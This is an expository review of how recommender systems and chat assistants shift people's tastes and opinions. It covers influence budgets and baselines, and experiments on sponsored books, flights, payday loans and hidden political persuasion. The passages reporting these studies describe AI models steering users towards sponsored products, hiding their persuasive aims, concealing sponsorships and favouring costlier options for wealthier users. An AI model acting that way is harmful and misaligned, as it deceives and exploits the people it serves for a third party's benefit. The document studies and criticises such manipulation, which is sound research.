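They tried two safe shifts. One was no change at all. The other, which they called the natural shift, was the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random. The designers can then train the recommender on a score that includes both:

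$$\sum_t \left(x_t\cdot u_t+\nu_1\,x_t\cdot u_0+\nu_2\,x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\right)$$

Here *x* describes the item the user chose and *u* describes her preferences. Multiplying them gives her engagement with the item. The first term uses her actual preferences at the time, the second her initial ones, and the third those she would have had with random recommendations. The weights ν set how much the last two terms matter. A recommender gets a low score if its choices suit only the preferences it has led her to have.

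The researchers tested this on simulated users, because only in a simulation could they know anyone's true preferences. They made users with certain tastes more predictable, and therefore easier to engage, so that a far-sighted recommender would have a reason to shift people towards those tastes. It did. These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Recommender | Engagement | Same choices judged by initial preferences | Same choices judged by natural preferences |
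|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, ordinary score | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, ordinary score | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, adjusted score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The adjusted recommender did well on the measures in the last two columns partly because the researchers had trained it on those measures. It also lost 30 per cent of the engagement. The researchers call this loss slight, but a company might disagree.

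Those recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. The adjusted recommender did almost as well when the researchers trained it on the neural network's predictions instead, as a real company would probably have to. The network was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It correctly ranked the ordinary far-sighted recommender below the adjusted one, but estimated the ordinary one's score by natural preferences at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. A company relying on that estimate could have thought a manipulative system was fairly harmless.

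### Five conditions and a budget

Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. They propose five conditions:

- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't set a person's immediate wants persistently against her goals and values.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she shouldn't wish that things had gone differently in some way that was readily available.
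- Bounded influence: her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: the system shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The second condition relies on the later self's approval, which the influence may have produced. The third doesn't depend on anyone's approval. If π is the system's way of behaving, π₀ the baseline and θ the person's preferences, the condition is

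$$\Delta(t)=d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B,\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}$$

Δ is the distance at time *t* between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences without it. *B* limits the total distance over the whole period, and δ limits the distance at each step.

Take the listener who asked for new music every Friday. Suppose that after a year without the assistant, 50 per cent of her listening would have been folk, 30 per cent jazz and 20 per cent electronic. With the assistant, the shares are 20, 30 and 50. A simple measure of the distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the differences:

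$$\tfrac12\left(|0.2-0.5|+|0.3-0.3|+|0.5-0.2|\right)=0.3$$

Thirty per cent of her listening has moved from one genre to another. If she began the year at 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a before-and-after comparison would give 0.4, which overstates the assistant's effect by including a change of 0.1 that would have happened anyway.

The budget limits the sum of the monthly distances. If the distance grows evenly to 0.3 over the year, the sum is 1.95. If it jumps to 0.3 in the first month and stays there, the sum is 3.6. A budget of 2 would allow the gradual change and forbid the sudden one, which seems to be the intention. But the sum depends on how long a change lasts as well as how big it is, so if she keeps her new taste for a second year, that adds another 3.6, even if the assistant never plays her another song.

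The formula has two other problems. Kanwal and Tran present the limit at each step as a limit on speed, but Δ measures the listener's distance from the baseline, so it limits how far away she can get. Limiting speed would require comparing each month with the one before. The formula also compares averages. If an assistant were equally likely to turn a listener entirely to folk or entirely to electronic music, her expected taste would be half of each. If she would have divided her time equally without the assistant, the formula would show no effect, even though she was certain to end up at one extreme. The definition of influence in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares probabilities of whole histories instead of averages.

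Engineers could fix both problems, but a better formula wouldn't show whether the influence was acceptable. Suppose the listener had told the assistant in January that she wanted to get into electronic music, and it spent the year finding and explaining good examples. Or suppose a record label had secretly paid to have the same songs recommended. The distance is 0.3 in both cases. Even a shift of 0.05 might well be more objectionable than the one she asked for if a label had secretly paid for it.

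### Which baseline?

The figure of 0.3 also depends on the comparison. Her year could have gone differently in several ways, and with made-up but plausible numbers, the same final shares of 20, 30 and 50 give very different results:

| Baseline | Folk, jazz and electronic shares (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste in January | 60, 30, 10 | 0.40 |
| A year of radio, friends and charts | 50, 30, 20 | 0.30 |
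| A year of random songs | 35, 30, 35 | 0.15 |
| A year with the same assistant, but no payment from the label | 25, 30, 45 | 0.05 |

None of these comparisons is neutral. Under the first, any change looks suspect, including changes that come with growing up. The second takes radio as the natural state, though record labels have tried to influence it for a century. Random songs reflect whatever the catalogue contains most of. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues said they would ideally have compared users with people who could examine everything on offer, but no such people exist, so they used random selection. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a system with a human tutor.

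The last baseline is the most useful when the complaint is about one feature, because it changes only that feature. Measured against it, the payment accounts for 0.05 of the shift. For the listening-time case, the equivalent would be an assistant trained only to match her requests. But this baseline keeps the rest of the assistant the same, so we can't use it to judge whether having an assistant at all has been good for her taste.

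A system can also change the baseline against which its influence is measured. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports a field experiment in which a short-video platform sent users a reminder to go to sleep, to reduce late-night use. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75 per cent, and the recommender learned from the new behaviour and reinforced it. If a platform trains one recommender on everybody's data, what the recommender learns from users in an experiment can also change what it shows the comparison group. The measured difference between the groups will then be too small.

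### Measurements on real users

Large companies can create a baseline by assigning users to groups at random. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment on Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each, more than enough to detect small changes. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of some other titles. The experiment measured how recommendations affected what people chose, but not whether they acquired a taste for what they chose.

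Studies of chatbots are smaller, but some ask people about their preferences directly. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a 28-day experiment with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who said they would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal ones, a difference of 12.8 points. Both groups used ChatGPT every day, so this difference measures the effect of the topic, not of having a chatbot. Participants also only reported their preferences and may not have acted on them.

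*Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows how a missing baseline could mislead researchers. Its 992 participants sought advice from a chatbot daily for five days, and some used a version that adapted to them. Several changes in how people dealt with the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, not from the adaptation. Researchers who had studied only the adaptive version might have attributed those changes to the adaptation.

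Researchers can't observe preferences directly, and each way of inferring them has a weakness. The method that Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022 assumes a particular rule connecting what people like with what they choose. The method still worked fairly well when they made the rule somewhat wrong, but real people may depart from it in ways the researchers didn't simulate. Asking people is no more reliable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 participants were shown what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave, and 92 per cent agreed that it still represented their preferences. That suggests little natural drift, but someone whose views had shifted slightly could easily have agreed with an old answer while looking at it. Kanwal and Tran add that asking can itself change a preference, because people often work out what they prefer only when asked.

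In the listener's case, shares of listening are particularly weak evidence of a changed preference, since an assistant can cut her folk listening to 20 per cent just by offering less folk. Kanwal and Tran suggest a partial remedy, comparing people's choices in a fixed situation. Researchers could give listeners who had used the assistant, and similar listeners who hadn't, the same list of unfamiliar songs with no recommendations or explanations. If the assistant's users still chose more electronic music, the assistant would have changed something in them and not only what they were offered. Repeating the test a few months after they stopped using it would show whether the change lasted.

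### Caps and growth

Even with a perfect measurement, a cap on influence would also limit changes that people want. A friend who turns someone into a jazz lover, or a teacher who gives a class a taste for Beethoven, might reach that cap in a term. People go to therapists to change. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that stays faithful to a patient's initial preferences. It might encourage his unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them when treatment began. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful path, as with addiction.

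Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers can manage the risk of manipulation by letting models adapt to each user only within safety limits that apply to everybody. Such limits would leave room for growth because they wouldn't restrict the size of a change in preference, but they might not catch a slow change in taste produced by many recommendations that were each acceptable.

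A large shift can also be treated as a reason to investigate. Carroll and colleagues proposed using their measure this way in 2022, and acknowledged that it would sometimes flag harmless systems. An investigator could then ask whether the listener had requested the change and whether anybody had paid for it. The service could also let her set her own limit on the shift and raise it when she wanted to explore. But an assistant that scores higher when her taste changes would have an incentive to talk her into raising the limit.

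## What chat assistants do to choices and opinions

A chat assistant can select a song, argue for it, and answer the listener's objections. Researchers have tested how much this affects people's choices of books and flights and their opinions on political policies, mostly in sessions lasting a few minutes.

### Persuading people to choose a book

Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one book each from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five books that best matched the request, and the software picked one of them at random to be "sponsored". On the search page, the software picked two of every ten results. A reader unaffected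 by the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion | Change in keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot lists them first, describes them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
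| Chatbot argues for them | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chatbot argues for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot argues for them and hides that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

For the third column, participants had to name the books they thought the system had favoured. The figure is the average share of those books that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

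Putting the sponsored books first had little effect, and the difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot could be due to chance. Position mattered much more in Music Lab, perhaps because people there were choosing a song to sample rather than a single item to keep. Arguing for the books had a large effect with all five models.

The transcripts suggest that the chatbots steered readers toward sponsored books by praising those books lavishly, tailoring the pitch to the reader, and underselling the alternatives with flat descriptions or small warnings. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The more a chatbot hedged about the other books, the more likely the reader was to choose a sponsored one. Outright false claims were rare. Salvi and colleagues let the chatbots choose their tactics, so something else about those conversations may explain both the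 hedging and the readers' choices.

This may be why labels helped so little. Readers who see a "Sponsored" tag can tell that they should be careful about one book, but not that the lukewarm remarks about the other four are part of the promotion. Still, the evidence against labels is weaker than it looks, because the labelled and unlabelled groups belonged to separate studies that began three weeks apart, and the observed fall of 5.7 points is compatible with no effect or with a fall of about 12 points. Even if the fall were 12 points, nearly half of the readers would still choose sponsored books.

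Telling the chatbot to hide its purpose made it tone down its tactics, which lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by about 20 percentage points. It still got one and a half times as many people to choose one as the neutral chatbot did, and only 14.6 per cent of participants reported any bias. A company that feared getting caught might accept the smaller effect to reduce the risk of detection.

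In every group, between 30 and 39 per cent of participants kept their book when they could take a dollar instead. Salvi and colleagues infer that the persuasion had produced genuine conviction. A more mundane explanation is that switching from one book to another would seldom have left participants with one they disliked, because all five books the chatbot retrieved suited their request and the whole catalogue came from lists of popular favourites. Most people also took the dollar although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so few can have wanted their book very much, however they had chosen it.

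The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the groups that had faced persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one-seventh. The share also fell where the chatbot had been neutral, so some of the drop may be a reaction to the debriefing, which described the study as being about manipulation. Most people who had kept their book stood by it. Although they had very little at stake, they passed something like Christman's later test of whether a person disavows the result once she knows how it came about.

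The experiment ended before anyone had read a book, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot changed people's lasting tastes. Someone it had persuaded to choose a thriller might have abandoned the book after a few pages or gone on to read thrillers for years.

### When the sponsored option costs more

It is hard to say that anyone lost much in the book experiment. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a choice that could clearly cost the customer money. They set up 23 AI models as assistants for a travel site and suggested, rather than ordered, that they favour certain airlines. When a simulated customer asked for a flight, the assistant could recommend one from a sponsoring airline or a similar one at roughly half the price.

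Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer versions of all three have since been released, so these figures are a poor guide to what customers would encounter today. The differences between models are more informative, because they mean the same instruction from a travel site can be nearly harmless with one model and expensive for customers with another.

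Wu and colleagues also had customers ask to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative anyway in 88 per cent of cases, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers, but the models failed to mention the sponsorship in an average of 65 per cent of the replies that brought up the alternative.

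That last figure should be read with some caution, because Wu and colleagues used another AI model to judge the replies. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models, ten of which anyone can download. They then had three models judge the same 1,000 replies from those ten. The share that hid a sponsorship was 5 per cent according to one judge and about a third according to the other two. The judges agreed much better about whether a reply had mentioned the sponsored flight.

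Maier and colleagues then tried what a customer could do about it. They added one of four short requests to her message and counted how often the models still recommended the dearer flight:

| What the customer added | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
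| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Put all the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but the request that worked best also included instructions on how to choose. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight worked nearly as well without a table, so the table may have added only a little.

This matters for music, where there are no prices to compare. The listener who asks for new music every Friday could still tell her assistant to disregard any sponsors, which worked well for flights, but she would first have to suspect that a sponsor was involved. Even then, if the assistant only passes on songs picked by a separate recommender, her request may never reach the software that takes sponsors into account.

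The results for loans are more alarming, partly because a person desperate for money is unlikely to ask for a comparison table. Both research teams told models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high cost, and then had a user describe money troubles. GPT-5.1 recommended a lender in 71 per cent of Wu and colleagues' trials. In Maier and colleagues' trials, the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, did so in all 200 cases, and the ten downloadable models in 958 of 1,000. The second team counted any mention of a lender, even an unfavourable one, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than 2 per cent.

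### Advertisements inside the answer, and beside it

An assistant could also slip a product into an answer about something else. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that did this. Their software assigned each conversation to one of 576 topics, inferred the user's interests, demographics and personality from what she had typed, and picked a relevant product at random from a list. The model then worked the product into its reply. The 179 participants used this chatbot, the same chatbot with a notice about the ads, or one without ads.

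People rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements. Perhaps a named product makes advice feel more concrete. Even with a notice, about half of the participants noticed no advertising. Once they learned about it, they described it as manipulative and intrusive. Few clicked on the notice, and some tried to change their privacy settings by asking the chatbot, which suggests that people expect to handle such matters in the conversation. With only about 60 people in each group, the exact ratings matter less than the difference between how people judged the replies before and after they knew about the advertising.

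OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults using the free version or the cheapest subscription. It has promised not to put them inside ChatGPT's answers. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence the answers and are labelled as sponsored and visually separate. It chooses them by matching what advertisers submit with the topic of the conversation, the user's earlier chats and her past reactions to advertisements. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not conversations. When the test began, OpenAI kept advertisements away from topics such as health and politics. Users can turn off personalisation, pay for a version without advertisements, or turn advertisements off on the free version and get fewer messages.

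ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the business was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, and that advertisers in most campaigns were paying for clicks or bidding for results. By 21 October, over 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The next day, Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) described how a custom language model works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auction between advertisers.

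If OpenAI keeps its promise, an ordinary advertisement in ChatGPT is closer to the neutral placements in the book experiment than to the persuasive chatbot. But some newer formats are more ambitious. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture advertisements, which can appear while a user waits for ChatGPT to generate an image. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which someone who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. 최 (2026), in the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, adds that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them apart from ChatGPT's own answers and from the user's earlier chat. These measures deal with the worry about hidden advertisements, but sponsored agents also recreate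 the fourth row of the book experiment's table, in which a chatbot argued for labelled products and more than half of the readers chose one. One difference is that people who click on an advertisement have at least shown some interest.

Outsiders can't easily check whether advertisements influence a chat assistant's answers. OpenAI reported in March that advertisements had not affected its measures of users' trust. That is reassuring about the advertisements people can see but very weak evidence about the answers, because hidden steering needn't reduce trust. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study preferred the replies that contained secret advertisements.

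A better check would be to ask the same model the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements, and compare the answers. This could expose an answer that favoured an advertiser only on the free version, but it would miss any favouritism that OpenAI had built into the model for everyone. The promise also doesn't address the subtler incentive to prolong conversations, since a company that sells advertisements earns more when people spend longer talking, much as in the listening-time case.

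### Which warnings work

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a notice the week before the requirement took effect. They had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that used facts and evidence to argue for a government policy and was instructed not to reveal its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. The label could hardly have helped, since at least 98 per cent of people in every group already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

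A third group saw the same label and the bot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind the bot. The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered. People may have reacted mainly to the order to conceal, in which case a notice about a sponsor that was open about its aim would reduce the bot's influence less.

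A bot that offers good evidence ought to persuade some people who know exactly what it is doing, so the 6.3 points that remained don't mean that the notice half failed.

Smith and colleagues' chatbot also lost most of its influence when people saw notices describing its tactics and hidden incentives. Both experiments suggest that people can use a notice explaining what the chatbot is designed to get them to do. The readers in the book experiment knew that the chatbot would promote some books, but they had no view to defend. Unlike someone who opposes a policy and has counterarguments ready, someone looking for a good novel wants suggestions and may not care who paid for them.

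Even a specific warning about a chatbot's flattery can fail to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people who had been in a dispute discussed it with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner warning about this flattery, and others saw a longer one that also described the harm it can do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them, which the researchers measured by asking participants how right they felt they had been and whether they meant to repair the relationship.

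A likely reason is that people don't look for faults in a verdict they hoped to hear. If so, a notice will protect people less from an assistant that flatters their taste than from one trying to sell them something.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All of these experiments had people discuss a set subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let people use an assistant for whatever they liked. They built an assistant with web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant spent eight weeks arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could bring the subject up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them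 finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments moved support by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A scale combining three questions measured the effects more precisely, at 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations respectively (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). The smaller effect was only just large enough to detect.

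The hidden arguments failed partly because the assistant seldom had occasion to make them. It raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten of the people it was meant to persuade never came across the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When the assistant did raise the subject, it devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

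Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately afterwards. The hidden persuader's effect was about three times the overall figure among people who had given it an opportunity to persuade them within a day of the final survey. This suggests that the influence fades, although those people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Because the experiment compares a few passing remarks, often made weeks before people were questioned, with a sustained argument made minutes before, it can't show that hiding an argument makes it less effective.

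The study shows that hiding an argument limits how much of it an assistant can deliver. Velez and colleagues add that a company would lose users if its assistant tried harder to persuade them. Their participants were slightly more likely than the comparison group to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less inclined to keep using it. But this deterrent looks fairly weak, since they trusted the assistant no less than the comparison group did and sent it about as many messages.

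The shortage of openings wouldn't protect the listener with the Friday playlist. She brings up music herself every week, so an assistant promoting a record label's music would never have to change the subject. In a side test closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented it favourably to some of them and gave others a balanced account. Views in the first group became more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101. The test measured opinions rather than tastes, but it shows that slanted answers on a subject users were asked to raise can still affect their views weeks later.

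### Effects that nobody intended

In these experiments, the models sometimes influenced customers in ways nobody had told them to. Wu and colleagues told their models to favour certain airlines, but did not tell them to charge wealthy people more. Yet the models recommended the more expensive flight 64.1 per cent of the time to customers who seemed well off and 48.6 per cent of the time to those who seemed poor. Maier and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the site's commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed its recommendations by at most 7 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed them by about 80 points.

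This could be considerate, since a rich traveller will miss the money less. But the customer didn't ask the assistant to guess her income and can't see that it has. A music assistant could make similar guesses about what sort of person likes opera, and a listener who is never offered it would have no reason to wonder why.

Assistants can also change what people want from assistants. In a study by Shi and colleagues, participants who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT became more willing to confide in AI, though nobody had tried to persuade them to.

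Chat assistants could also make people's choices more alike. The book experiment was unlikely to produce this because the software picked sponsored books separately for each search, so the chatbots promoted different titles to different readers. A real publisher would pay to promote the same title in thousands of conversations. If the persuasion worked as well as it did in the experiment, many people would end up with the same book, each believing the assistant had found it for them. The same could happen without a sponsor if a popular model tended to recommend the same books.

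None of these experiments used music, although Spotify's DJ and prompted playlists already comment on the songs they choose. The book experiment suggests that these comments deserve more attention than the order of the songs, since arguing for a book had a much larger effect than listing it first. But a song differs from a book because the listener hears it within minutes and can skip it, so a misleading recommendation may get her to play a song without making her like it.

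Or the remark may change how the song sounds to her. A friend who explains what to listen for in a jazz record can make it more enjoyable, and an assistant might do the same for a track a label had paid to promote. A streaming service could find out by giving random groups of listeners the same songs with different remarks or none, then checking what they chose to play six months after the remarks stopped.

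## Criteria for telling manipulation from curation

Radio regulators needed to ask only whether a station had concealed a payment. An assistant can change a listener's taste without any payment, and the definitions of manipulation give conflicting answers about several such cases. The six questions below are this reference's own proposal for judging them. No law or company has adopted the set, but each question rests on a particular finding or argument:

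1. Purpose: did the assistant select the option for the user's purposes or for someone else's?
2. Disclosure: if an outside interest affected the selection, did the user learn of it where it acted, in a way she could act on?
3. Means: did the influence work through true information and her own experience, or through false signals and exploited weaknesses?
4. Approval: would she approve on learning how it worked, judging from before the change and from after it?
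5. Extent: how far has she moved from where she would otherwise be, and can she undo it?
6. Depth: did the influence reach her values or only her tastes?

### Where the questions come from

In law, an agent is someone who acts on another person's behalf, as a broker does. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which applies agency law to AI, quotes the legal scholar Deborah DeMott's rule that an agent may not exploit gaps or ambiguities in a client's instructions to benefit itself or a third party unless the client consents. Requests for music leave almost everything unspecified. Hundreds of new releases might suit a listener who wants something fresh every Friday, so her assistant could favour a paying label each week without disobeying her. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent whose hidden instructions favour certain sellers even when a lower price is available, and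 which therefore works for the company that deployed it, "and not entirely for the user".

Working out whose purposes a selection served requires a comparison. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the change that a commercial intervention makes to the chance of a particular recommendation:

$$P(x\mid do(\pi),u,c)-P(x\mid do(\varnothing),u,c)$$

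Here *x* is the product, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the conversation, π the intervention and ∅ no intervention. If a label's song tops the list 30 per cent of the time with a payment and 10 per cent without it, the payment's influence is 20 percentage points. The definition covers companies that favour their own products as well as those that take money from others. For tastes, it makes sense to widen the definition to include any aim that isn't the user's, such as saving on royalties or improving the user's diet. A motive that doesn't change the selection doesn't count, so a company may profit from recommending well.

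The idea of disclosure comes from payola law. The user must also be able to act on the disclosure, because labels had only a weak effect in the book experiment. Qiu and Mei add that even someone who recognises a paid mention can't easily discount it, because she doesn't see what would have appeared in its place. When Smith and colleagues tried an early version of their notices on 12 volunteers, people read the short tags under individual messages, but hardly anyone used a side panel that listed every tactic in detail. One volunteer said the tags explained a feeling that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". For the Friday playlist, a usable notice might be a line under the song saying that its record label paid for the place, with a button that replaces it with the song that would otherwise have been there.

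On the question of means, the false download counts in Music Lab would count as manipulation under every definition. But true statements can also mislead, like the small warnings that chatbots attached to unsponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Some of those chatbots also presented a sponsorship as a sign of quality. An auditor could check for slanted warnings by changing which book is sponsored and running the conversation again. If the warning moves to the book that is no longer sponsored, it was there to promote the sponsored one.

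Repetition is harder to classify because it gives the listener real experience of a song but may also lead her to mistake familiarity for quality. Her own view of the method therefore matters a good deal. The approval question, which draws on the arguments of Crisp and Christman, is mainly about the method when put to her earlier self and mainly about the music when put to her later self. For instance, readers in the book experiment who kept a promoted book after the debriefing had approved of the book, but not necessarily of the chatbot's methods.

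The criterion of extent comes from the research on baselines. Reversing a shift involves both the system's record of the user and the user's own taste. Qiu and Mei point out that a brand preference stored in an assistant's memory can affect every later conversation and doesn't expire on its own. Deleting that record is easy if the company allows it, but the user's taste may stay changed afterward. The most a service can do then is offer her the old music again and see whether she still enjoys it.

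Depth matters because people use their values to judge everything else, including whether an assistant has treated them fairly.

### How the answers combine

An influence is manipulation if it is aimed at a person and has at least one of these faults:

- Hidden interest: an aim other than hers changed what the assistant offered or told her, and she did not learn of it in a way she could act on.
- Corrupt method: it worked through false signals or an exploited weakness, and she had not agreed to that method beforehand.

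An influence is aimed if somebody knew what effect it was having and kept it going, or if the software would have behaved differently had the influence not worked. This excludes honest mistakes. If an assistant wrongly tells a listener that a singer won a Grammy, it has misinformed her, but it has manipulated her only if the error is there because such errors get songs played.

Either a dishonest method or a hidden interest is enough to make influence manipulative. Suppose the listener asks for help getting into opera, and the assistant invents popularity figures to keep her going. It serves only the goal she gave it, but its method is dishonest. An assistant that describes every song honestly but conceals that a record label chose them is serving a hidden interest.

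Payment alone doesn't make a recommendation manipulative, because a listener who sees that a label paid to promote a song and plays it anyway has had a fair chance to refuse. A large effect doesn't make it manipulative either. Someone who asks an assistant to teach her to love opera, and subscribes to the opera house by the end of the year, has changed more than most people manipulated by advertising, but she asked for the change.

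A person's approval can excuse a method of influence. Diana wants her AI trainer to nag her when she is tired, so she has agreed to pressure that would be objectionable from a shop. Approval can't excuse a hidden interest in the same way, because DeMott's rule requires actual consent, which a company can easily ask for. Disapproval alone doesn't prove manipulation. If a friend openly and honestly turns a listener into a jazz lover, she might resent him and would be entitled to tell him to stop, but he has not manipulated her.

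Extent and depth affect how serious a case is, how soon someone should investigate and what the remedy should be, but they don't determine whether it is manipulation. People's later approval is also weaker evidence when the change is deep, so an auditor examining a change in values has to rely more on what the assistant told people and whether it was true.

### Six verdicts

The first four cases are possible histories of how the listener's taste moved from folk to electronic music. In the fifth, a user asks an assistant for dinner recipes, and the developer has instructed it to steer everyone towards healthier food. In the last, a slant in an assistant's training data gradually shifts its users' political values, though nobody intended it.

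| Case | Verdict | Evidence an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Acceptable curation, however far her taste moved | The goal the company used in training, and its record of commercial deals |
| Disclosed payment | Acceptable paid promotion, if the assistant describes paid and unpaid songs by the same standard | The notice as she saw it, and the descriptions when a different song is the paid one |
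| Hidden payment | Manipulation, even if she loves the music | The contract, and the same requests run with and without the payment |
| Listening time | Careless curation, which becomes manipulation if the company finds the shift and leaves it, or if the software shifts tastes because this raises listening | Dated internal analyses, and simulations in which a change of taste does and doesn't raise listening |
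| Healthier eating, unasked | Acceptable if the assistant is open about it and stops on request, otherwise manipulation | The developer's instructions, the assistant's answer when a user asks why, and its behaviour after a refusal |
| Political values, unintended | A serious fault but not manipulation, until the company knows and leaves it | A random comparison with a more balanced version, and a record of what the company knew |

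In the disclosed-payment case, if the listener's assistant talked down songs no one had paid to promote, as the chatbots in the book experiment did with unsponsored books, its method would be corrupt whatever the notice said.

The verdict on hidden payment still applies when the listener is delighted with her new music, though people may resist it in that case. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has breached her duty even if the investment does well, because the wrong is in how she made the decision. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar point about an AI agent that buys from a more expensive seller because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The agent has been helpful, since the user still pays less than the maximum she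 set, but it has also been disloyal.

The trustee example goes further than the six questions. Suppose an auditor runs the listener's requests a thousand times and finds that the payment never changed a song or a word. Lange would still see a conflict of interest, and a regulator might well want to prohibit the deal. But the payment had no effect on what the listener heard, so it can't have manipulated her.

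The listening-time case is the most open to dispute of the six. Lange distinguishes feedback that tracks users' benefit, which is harmless, from measures of satisfaction, which are an imperfect guide to it. Relying on an imperfect measure is at first a question of competence, but it becomes disloyal if the company knows the measure is failing and won't fix it because that would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start, so on this account the streaming company is at fault even before anyone notices a change in the listener's taste.

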